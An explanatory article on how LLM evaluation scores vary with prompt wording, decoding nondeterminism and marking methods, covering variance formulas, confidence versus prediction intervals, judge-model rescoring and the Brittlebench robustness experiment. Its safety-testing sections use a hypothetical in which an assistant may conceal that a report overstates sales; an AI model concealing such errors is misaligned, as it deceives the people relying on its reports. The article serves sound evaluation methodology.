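# How much AI model behaviour varies under small changes in prompt or context, and how to measure and bound it

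## What varies when a prompt changes, and what an error interval covers

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers test these models on collections of items, which may be exam questions, requests that a model ought to refuse, or staged scenarios in which it could deceive someone or break a rule. They report the result as a percentage, such as the share of correct answers or the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the model does what the test counts as misconduct. Each item could have been worded in many other ways that would have served as well, and a different wording might have produced a different percentage. The size of that difference, and whether published error margins allow for it, matter most when a low violation rate is used as evidence that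 a model is safe to use.

Take a question about honesty at work, in three versions:

- An assistant finds that the monthly report overstates sales. Should it tell the manager? Answer yes or no.
- Answer yes or no: should an assistant tell the manager if it finds that the monthly report overstates sales?
- SITUATION: monthly report overstates sales; assistant has noticed. QUESTION: should the assistant tell the manager? ANSWER (yes/no):

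All three mean the same thing, but a model may answer yes to two of them and no to the third. It may also keep the same verdict but change the form of its answer, giving a bare "yes" to one and, to another, three paragraphs of advice that never say "yes" or "no", which a marking program can't mark.

A test built from such questions has several sources of variation. The items differ, and a model that would report inflated sales might keep quiet about a colleague's expenses. Within one item, the wording, the order of instructions or answer options, the format, and the names of people and firms can all change. A version that changes only these surface features and keeps the task is a wording variant. The item's context can also change, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any earlier conversation and the list of tools the model may use. A rerun, meaning a repeated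 call with exactly the same prompt and settings, can also give a different answer, because the model gives each possible next token a probability and the software then draws one at random. Finally, where no answer key exists, a judge has to score the answer. The judge is either a person or another model, and judges disagree with one another.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature one, it samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. At zero, it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Testers often assume this makes the result repeatable.

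In practice, greedy decoding often doesn't give the same answer each time a prompt is run. Computers round numbers as they add, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders gives two different totals in BF16, a 16-bit number format. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference of that size can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations of hardware and batch size. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the configurations in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. This was the extreme case,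 and on another mathematics set the same model varied by about 1 point.

Users of a commercial service have little control over any of this. The server handles several customers' prompts in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which follows work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the same prompt can land in a different batch on each call. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that varying server load is the main reason nearly all such services give unrepeatable output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the flipped tokens to the same cause. Some models do not offer the setting at all. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has sampling parameters, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a reseller of access to models.

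Even if the arithmetic were perfect, temperature zero would hide the model's uncertainty without removing it. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding returns a single output even when the model spreads its probability over many. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% under one wording of the sales question and 49% under another. The rewording lowers the rate of yes answers by two percentage points at temperature one, but from 100% to 0% at temperature zero.

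Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness between reruns but can increase the variance between questions, which rerunning cannot average away. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, so the variance triples to 1/4. The mean score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature one and 75% at zero. Miller advises testers not to change the temperature unless they want to know how the model behaves at the new one.

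### Four quantities that one percentage might estimate

The estimand is the quantity a tester wants to know, as opposed to the number the test gave. A violation rate has at least four possible estimands. Suppose a model's true violation rate varies across all reasonable wordings of a prompt, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

One quantity to estimate is the violation rate under one fixed prompt. A firm that will deploy the model with a single frozen prompt needs only this rate, so if it is 17%, the rates under other wordings are irrelevant. Another is the average over a population of prompts, here 20%, which suits a general statement about the model or a forecast of total violations across many users. A third is the rate under a new prompt that somebody has yet to write, which calls for a range rather than a single number. If the rates follow a bell curve,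 about 95% of new wordings will have a true rate between 12% and 28%. The last is the worst rate, which depends on the number of wordings. The highest of 100 would typically be near 30% and the highest of 10,000 near 35%, and a person who deliberately searches for a bad wording may find a rate well above either.

Each target needs its own interval. The usual method, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, starts from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in sampling. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The method's coverage is the share of its intervals, over many uses, that contain the true value, which should be 95%.

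An interval's coverage can fall short because the method works poorly with few items or because the interval estimates the wrong quantity. In a comparison of methods for right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that coverage at 15 items was 69% for the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, and 96% for the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. Adding items fixes the first problem but worsens the second. Messing took matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and computed ordinary intervals from one judge model and one prompt. Measured against the average over three judges and five prompt variants, coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but fell to 78% at 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result of one particular set-up.

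### Two valid intervals from one data set

Choosing between a fixed prompt and a population of prompts is similar to choosing between a fixed set of test items and a population of items. Statisticians of AI testing have worked out the second choice more fully. The main official text is AI 800-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as the report is titled (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

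The NIST team computed both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the two measures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The estimates are similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is far too wide for benchmark accuracy. The team also fitted a regression model (a generalized linear mixed model), which narrows the interval for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

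Both intervals are correct because each describes a different repetition of the test. If a second tester uses the same questions, only the model's random draws can change the score. If the second tester writes new questions of the same kind, the score also depends on how hard those questions are. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the limiting case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on that set every time, but its score would vary on a new set of problems.

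Real data come close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models write programs for 99 recent exercises from the website LeetCode, five times each under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the exercises. Pooling the 495 runs per prompt as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new exercises, and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed 99. For a model that passes half its runs, with the median level of agreement between runs, the standard error works out to 1.1 percentage points for the fixed set and 4.5 for new exercises, while the pooled formula gives 2.2.

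Researchers partly disagree about when the fixed set of questions is the proper target. Ye includes reports on a published benchmark and comparisons of two models on the same problems among the cases where it is the scientific target. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, allows it only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public, or famous open problems in mathematics. He gives the example of two models that guess on a test of 100 true/false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since the standard deviation of each score is 5 questions. Wang's position seems stronger for tests of deception or rule-breaking, because the hundred invented offices in a scenario set stand in for situations that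 the model will meet later. An interval that covers only variation between reruns leaves out the main source of uncertainty about those situations. Messing lists several well-known benchmarks with rerun-only intervals and tells readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval for new exercises by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, at the single temperature they tested. The gain is larger when more items are of middling difficulty, and it would reach 42% in Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread. Reruns also help a good deal in comparisons. When two models answer the same questions, the same ones tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation between items cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang found that the remaining variation is typically more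 rerun noise than item noise. A tester needs at least two runs per item to separate these two sources of noise.

### The variance of a mean

Wording adds to this as a further source of variance. Let a test use *N* items, put each item in *V* wording variants, and run each combination *R* times. With the temperature, the model and the judge held fixed, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NVR}$$

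and the standard error is its square root. This is a shortened form of a formula in Messing, which has further terms for judges and temperature. The first term reflects differences between items. The second, the between-wording variance, reflects wordings that raise or lower the score across the board. The third covers wordings that help on some items and hurt on others, and the last covers chance in the output. What matters most is the denominators. Only *V* reduces the second term, and no quantity of items or reruns touches it.

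Ignoring the last two terms, suppose the standard deviation is 40 points between items and 4 points between wordings. With 400 items, the item term gives a standard error of 40/√400 = 2.0 points. The naive interval, which a tester computes from a single wording, includes only this error. Adding the wording variance of 16 to the item variance of 4 gives a combined standard error of √20 ≈ 4.5 points.

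| Items | Wordings | Standard error from items alone | Standard error with wording | Coverage of the items-only 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 15% |
| 400 | 16 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 92% |

In the last column, the target is the average over wordings and errors are assumed to be bell-shaped. Using 25 times as many items hardly improves the estimate, but it shrinks the naive interval to a fifth of its width, so the interval misses the target five times out of six. Using sixteen wordings with the original 400 items works far better. A tester can do this with the same 400 calls by randomly dividing the items among the wordings, 25 to each. If the last two terms are ignored, the standard error is the same 2.2.

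Running all 400 items in all 16 wordings gives 6,400 answers, but they are not independent. Rewordings of one item are related, like questions about the same passage in a reading test. Treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, which is too small. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, tripled once the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

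All of these figures concern the average over wordings. To predict the result for a new wording, the tester needs a prediction interval, which also allows for how far that wording may fall from the average. In the case with 16 wordings, the variance of the average is 5 and the new wording adds another 16, so the 95% interval for the true rate under the new wording is plus or minus 9.0 points, against 4.4 for the average. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval would never be narrower than about plus or minus 7.8 points, because the true rate varies from wording to wording. Neither interval bounds the true rate under the worst wording.

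### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the variants ask the same thing. Messing requires them to have the same task or scoring rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. His trial with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how much this requirement can affect the result. He excluded one of five prompt variants, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and had many responses cut off before they could count as answers. With the other four, the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the mean. If he had kept the fifth and marked the cut-off responses as wrong, that share would have been 70%. The exclusion looks right, since the fifth variant measured something other than knowledge. But a tester who decides such cases after seeing the scores could make wording sensitivity look very small or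 very large, so testers should set the rule for including variants beforehand.

The variants must also come from a population that someone can describe. This condition is hard to meet for test items and harder for wordings. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public exercises as items, and acknowledge that treating them as a random draw from a wider population is an idealisation. Sixteen paraphrases written by another language model are a sample of what that model writes, which may be much tidier than what people type, and the interval would then hold only for tidy paraphrases. A single wording gives no information about the variance between wordings, so a tester who has only one must get that figure from another source, such as a small pilot study with several variants. A plus-or-minus interval also breaks down for violation rates close to zero, since a rate of 1% cannot fall by 4 points.

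The conclusion of the worked example depends on the wording standard deviation being 4 points. If it were half a point, the standard error at 400 items would be 2.1 points instead of 2.0, and the naive interval would work well. The four MMLU variants that Messing kept gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, a range of 1.4 points.

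## Benchmark answers rescored: how much sensitivity comes from the marking

Messing's range of 1.4 points is much smaller than the figures that first made prompt sensitivity a well-known problem. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported that LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, could gain or lose up to 76 points of accuracy on a task through changes in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. An interval from a single prompt would be close to worthless if wording effects were usually that large, but later work suggests that many of the lost points were correct answers that the marking program failed to recognise.

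### Formats, paraphrases and order

Sclar and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples, and the item. They generated formats with a small grammar that splits a line such as "Passage: ..." into a label, a separator and a slot for the text. They could vary the separator, the spacing, the label's capitals and the numbering of any list, but not the label's words, so every format kept the task the same. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points.

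Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items would take 320,000 calls per task, so Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling to search for the best and worst formats with fewer calls. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on 20 new items, and updates that format's distribution with the results, so promising formats get most of the calls. After using half its calls, it looks for the worst format by picking the lowest draw instead. With 51,200 calls, this search came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, compared with 4 points when the formats shared the calls evenly. Over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had a median of 6 and a maximum of 56.

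Spread grows with the number of formats tried, which makes it a poor guide to the error in a typical single-format result. The standard deviation is more useful. For LLaMA-2-7B, the median standard deviation across 30 tasks was about 4 points, computed across 500 formats. That is still serious, because in the earlier worked example, with a wording effect of the same size, the naive interval from 400 items had only 62% coverage. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, depending on the pair of models, so using the same format for every model doesn't make a comparison fair.

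In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions for 25 tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases and the team checked them by hand, which left about 240 valid ones per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. They tested up to 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, including Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5-Turbo. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced model rankings that disagreed more than they agreed.

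Some of the edits were tiny. In a task that asks for a word without a given letter, replacing the final full stop with a colon raised the accuracy of a model called Nous-Hermes from 4% to 65%. Mizrahi and colleagues' accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the task has one item per letter of the alphabet and that the model went from 1 correct answer to 17. That is a big change, but a score on 26 items has a standard error of up to 10 points, and the team chose these examples because the differences were large.

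The order of worked examples and answer options can also affect results. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the worked examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often didn't suit another. A 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues found that models that could take in hundreds of examples were much less sensitive to their order. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found significant effects from the order of answer options. One, by Molfese and colleagues, attributes the problem to the methods that extract answers from the model's output.

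### How a program marks a correct answer wrong

In log-likelihood scoring, one of the two usual forms of automatic marking, the program reads the probability that the model gives to each option letter, such as A, B, C or D, as the next token after the prompt. It records the most likely letter as the answer, without the model writing a reply. This works badly when the model would have started its reply with something other than an option letter. Suppose it is about to write "The answer is B" and gives the token "The" a probability of 97%. The four letters might then have probabilities of a few hundredths of a percent each, and if A is slightly ahead of B, the program records A. If the prompt template ended in "Answer:" instead, the model might put nearly all its probability on B. The score would change even though the model would have given a user the same answer both times.

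In answer matching, the model writes a reply and a program looks for the expected text in it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the reply "Fifty years", which gets half marks from a formula that counts shared words because the answer key has "50 years". A stricter program that requires an exact match would give it no marks. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for two of their three benchmarks and acknowledge that it is somewhat strict.

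Sclar and colleagues' results already showed signs of the problem. They mainly used log-likelihood scoring, but when they required the reply to begin with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under this stricter rule also correlated at 0.64 to 0.96 with how often the reply matched any valid option, right or wrong, which means that a bad format often produced replies the program couldn't read.

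One of their tasks is to classify a passage as one of four types of stereotype. With log-likelihood scoring, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. With answer matching, what appears to be the same edit lowered it from 61% to 33%. The edit could hardly have made a model both much better and much worse at recognising stereotypes, so at least one of these changes must come largely from the marking.

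### Twelve templates, marked twice

Hua and colleagues tested this explanation directly by marking answers in both ways. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks had multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond), and three required written answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA). GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to make 12 templates for each benchmark. The team first marked the answers with rigid rules on every benchmark except SimpleQA, which has no such rules. For the multiple-choice questions they used log-likelihood scoring, which they could apply only to the open models. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the answers on all six benchmarks,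 giving it the question, the correct answer and the model's reply and asking whether the two answers matched.

The largest difference was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged across the templates from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The models' rankings also varied less between templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and −1 if they reverse it. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation over all pairs of templates rose from 0.30 under log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

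| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models. The NarrativeQA correlations cover LLaMA-3.1 and the three commercial models, and the last two rows cover all seven. The last column comes from human marking of one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

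The templates help to explain why log-likelihood scoring did so badly. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a reply in a set form, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and another four number the options instead of lettering them. Log-likelihood scoring looks for a bare option as the next token, so it will have trouble with a model that follows the first kind of instruction. The standard deviation of 28 points therefore mostly reflects how well the template suits the scoring method. Testers don't need a judge model for everything, though. The rules for MATH simplify algebraic expressions before comparing them, so they accept a correct answer in several forms, and they gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

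When the judge marked the answers, most of the seven models' ARC-Challenge scores had standard deviations across wordings of between 0.5 and 1.1 points. If the true standard deviation is 1 point, a naive interval from 400 items covers the average over wordings 92% of the time, compared with 62% for 4 points under the same assumptions. A tester could reasonably ignore wording for a test like this.

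Older models showed the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to a judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. Marking errors may therefore account for much of the sensitivity in the early studies too, though Hua and colleagues did not rescore those studies' answers. Sclar and colleagues also mostly tested models without chat training, which may have handled unusual formats less well. It is unclear whether marking errors explain much of the sensitivity in newer models, since the Brittlebench experiment on frontier models suggests they do not.

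Some of these results remained unstable even with the judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for all seven models, but a high correlation is easier to reach if the commercial models are clearly better than the open ones, because then no template would rank an open model above a commercial one.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

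To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 answers by hand: 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The students mostly agreed with the judge, but their marks also show how often correctness depended on the template, which makes the claim that models are robust look weaker. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others for 48% of the questions. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so even the low end of the range is about a third of the questions.

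An average score can stay almost constant while this happens, because some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Take a test of 200 questions in which 96 are unstable, and suppose that the model answers each of these correctly under a random half of the templates, independently of the others. The number of correct answers among the 96 then has a variance of 96 × 1/4 = 24, so its standard deviation is 4.9 questions, or 2.4 percentage points on the whole test. The total score would look fairly stable even though nearly half of the model's answers depended on the template.

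In the variance formula, this variation falls under the item-by-wording term, which shrinks as the number of items grows, so the two halves of the Hua result are compatible. The uncertainty interval around the average score on a long test needs little or no widening to account for wording. But the average is a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular item right under a new wording, and on GPQA-Diamond that uncertainty is large.

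The human check also has two limits. All the models ran at temperature zero, where a small change in the prompt can flip the answer if two answers are nearly tied, and there were no reruns at a higher temperature to show how often the same prompt would give different answers. Some of the instability may therefore be the model guessing on hard questions. The MATH templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording, so the instability in 32% of questions there can't be attributed to wording alone.

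### Vague prompts and separating characters

A model's answers may also vary because the prompt lacks instructions. Pecher and colleagues call such prompts underspecified. A minimal prompt for sorting film reviews might be just the review followed by "Sentiment:", while an instruction prompt states the task and lists the permitted answers. The team compared ten prompts of each kind on three small Llama models, in both plain and instruction-tuned versions (the latter are trained further to follow instructions). When the plain LLaMA-3.1-8B was scored by log-likelihood on MMLU, its mean accuracy was 44% with the minimal prompts (standard deviation 14 points) and 57% with the instruction prompts (standard deviation 0.6 points).

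The gap was wider when the model had to write its answer. On film reviews, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 14% with minimal prompts and 91% with instruction prompts. Models often responded to a minimal prompt by continuing the text, for example with more about the film, so the program found no label to mark. The 14% can't mean that the model misjudged most of the reviews, because random guessing would have scored 50%. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The kind of prompt made only a marginal difference to the classifiers' results, and the problems appeared mainly in the last layers, which produce the output. This suggests that the models usually represented the answer internally under either kind of prompt.

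Better instructions did not always help. On a set of news articles, the instruction prompts had lower accuracy and a higher standard deviation than the minimal ones under log-likelihood scoring. Underspecification also does not explain all of the earlier findings. Pecher and colleagues list the work of Sclar and colleagues among the studies whose prompts contained no task description, but Sclar and colleagues report that each of their prompts began with the task's instruction. Pecher and colleagues accept that Mizrahi and colleagues found large effects with well-specified prompts, and note that such studies often made larger changes to the prompts.

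Su and colleagues made an even smaller change, varying only the character that separated the worked examples in their prompts. They tried 30 characters, such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. On MMLU, the spread in scores was between 16 and 29 points for four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Without the question mark and the colon, GPT-4o's spread would have been 18 points.

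These figures have the same weakness as the early ones. Su and colleagues seem to have used log-likelihood scoring for the open models. For GPT-4o they wrote their own text filter, because the standard one misread its replies. They did not have a judge mark the same answers, so some of the lost points may be correct answers that the filter missed. Their evidence for a real effect comes from a separate task, in which the model looks up a key in a list and gives the matching value. Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0% to 95% on this task, depending on the separator. The key it needed also had 25% more influence on its output with a line break than with a space, so the separator seems to affect how the model uses its prompt.

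Telling the model which character separates the examples raised average accuracy, as one would expect if the prompts had been unclear, but it didn't reliably reduce the spread. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the larger Llama model's average rose from 52% to 78% and its spread fell from 40 points to 18. The smaller model's average rose from 30% to 58%, but its spread grew from 29 points to 46. Testers should check separately that the prompt is clear and that the marking is fair before they treat a large spread as a property of the model.

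### When the judge decides what counts as a violation

Marking can distort safety tests in the same way. If a program counts a reply as a refusal only when it contains "I can't", a prompt wording that leads the model to say "That's not something I'll help with" will appear to raise the violation rate. A judge model would fix this error. But the judge's task in the Hua experiment was easy, because it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched. Tests of deception or rule-breaking often have no such answer, so the judge has to apply a definition of misconduct.

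Agreement was already lower where the replies were less uniform. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 between the judge and the students' majority verdict on GPQA-Diamond but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the answers were short free-form phrases. Agreement among the students was about as low on NarrativeQA (0.69 on a similar measure). The choice of judge can also affect how sensitive a model appears. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its scores across the templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked those answers.

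A judge marking exam answers is right to ignore differences of style, because a correct answer is correct in any words, but in a safety test those differences can be part of the behaviour. Suppose an assistant notices that a report overstates sales. Under one wording of the prompt it tells the manager at once, and under another it says that it would "look into the figures first". A lenient judge passes both replies and finds no effect of wording, while a strict one counts the second as concealment. Neither has misread the text, so the tester has to define concealment before measuring how much its rate varies. Keeping the full replies would also help, because a second judge could then mark them and show whether the variation between wordings remains.

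Safety tests also tend to have fewer items, so unstable answers cancel out less. In the example of 200 questions, with 48% of them unstable, the total score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across templates. In a test of ten scenarios with the same proportion unstable, it would be 11 points, even if the judge never made a mistake.

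## Typos, padding and paraphrases: the Brittlebench experiment

Another language model wrote the prompts in the Hua experiment, so they were tidy, whereas people make typing errors, leave out words and paste in stray quotation marks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added flaws like these to standard test questions and also paraphrased the questions. They tested larger models on the altered versions, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Some changes lowered these two models' accuracy by 6 to 9 points. The team attributes up to half of the variance in a model's answers to the prompt, though neither figure converts directly into the width of an interval.

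### Fifteen ways to change a question

The team used 15 changes of four kinds:

- Word-level changes: typing errors, deleted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), extra spaces between words or around punctuation, words run together, and words split in two.
- Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Added context: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase.
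- Paraphrase: a rewording by GPT-4o that changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything it liked.

Most of the results come from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. Two more tests require written output, which is short programs for HumanEval and school mathematics for GSM8K. The main experiment used the two commercial models, three Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

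The experiment only works if the changes don't alter the right answer. Deleting stop words, for example, could reverse a question, because lists of stop words often include "not". In a check of the altered questions, 99.8% of the judged cases kept the information needed for the answer. Three people also rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. Unanswerable questions therefore can't explain much of the lost accuracy, though a question can keep all its information and still be harder to read.

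### Splitting the variance of right and wrong answers

Romanou and colleagues adapted their variance split from Wang, who had separated differences between items from differences between reruns. Write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *Y<sub>ij</sub>* be the result for item *i* in version *j* of the prompt. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\big(\text{mean}_j\,Y_{ij}\big)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}_i\big(\text{Var}_j\,Y_{ij}\big)}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

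The item part is large when some items are hard in every version and others are easy in every version. The prompt part is large when the same item comes out right in some versions and wrong in others. Here is an invented example with four items:

| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
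| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt part is the average of the last column, (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. For the item part, the shares 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a mean of 0.5, and their squared distances from it are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.25, the total variance of the 16 answers, half of which are right, so the prompt accounts for 50% of the variance.

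In this table the model scores 75% with the original and the paraphrase but 25% with typos or padding. If the answers to item 3 were reversed, so that the model got it right only with typos or padding, every version would score 50%. The average would no longer depend on the wording, yet the prompt part would still be half of the variance. The prompt part is the sum of the between-wording variance and the item-by-wording variance, and only the second averages out as a test gets longer. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance to the prompt for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, but with either share the naive interval around the average could be about right or far too narrow.

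The prompt part of the variance also includes rerun noise, because the team ran each version only once. Suppose wording has no effect on a model, which always answers 80% of the items correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Over 16 versions (the original and 15 changes), the expected prompt part would still be 52% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound, and they expect rerun noise to inflate it mainly for models they accessed through a company's service. Rerun noise can be large when models write out their answers. In Wang's comparisons of models on a mathematics test, the standard error from reruns was typically more than twice the standard error from items.

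The team acknowledges that the share also depends on which changes they chose, since harsher typos would raise it. But the split misses any case where a change in the prompt turns one wrong answer into another.

### Largest drops and average drops

Romanou and colleagues averaged the drop in accuracy for each version of a change over the six multiple-choice tests, then reported the largest average for each kind of change. The average drops below are calculated from their figures for the single changes. All numbers are percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

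| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5, largest drop | Claude Opus 4.5, average drop | GPT-5, largest drop | GPT-5, average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 3.2 | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 5.5 |
| Padding | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | −0.2 | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) | 0.0 |
| Added context | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 1.0 | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) | 4.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.1 | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) | 5.0 |

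Picking the largest drop inflates the result. If six changes had the same true effect and differed only by normally distributed noise, the largest would on average lie 1.3 standard deviations above the true value. With three changes, it would lie 0.8 above. The word-level group has six changes and the others have three, so its largest drop tends to be inflated more. Averaging the changes in each group avoids this problem. It roughly halves Claude's word-level drop and, for GPT-5, nearly removes the difference between word-level changes and paraphrases. Reporting the largest drop can also hide an improvement. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but its reported largest drop is 0.

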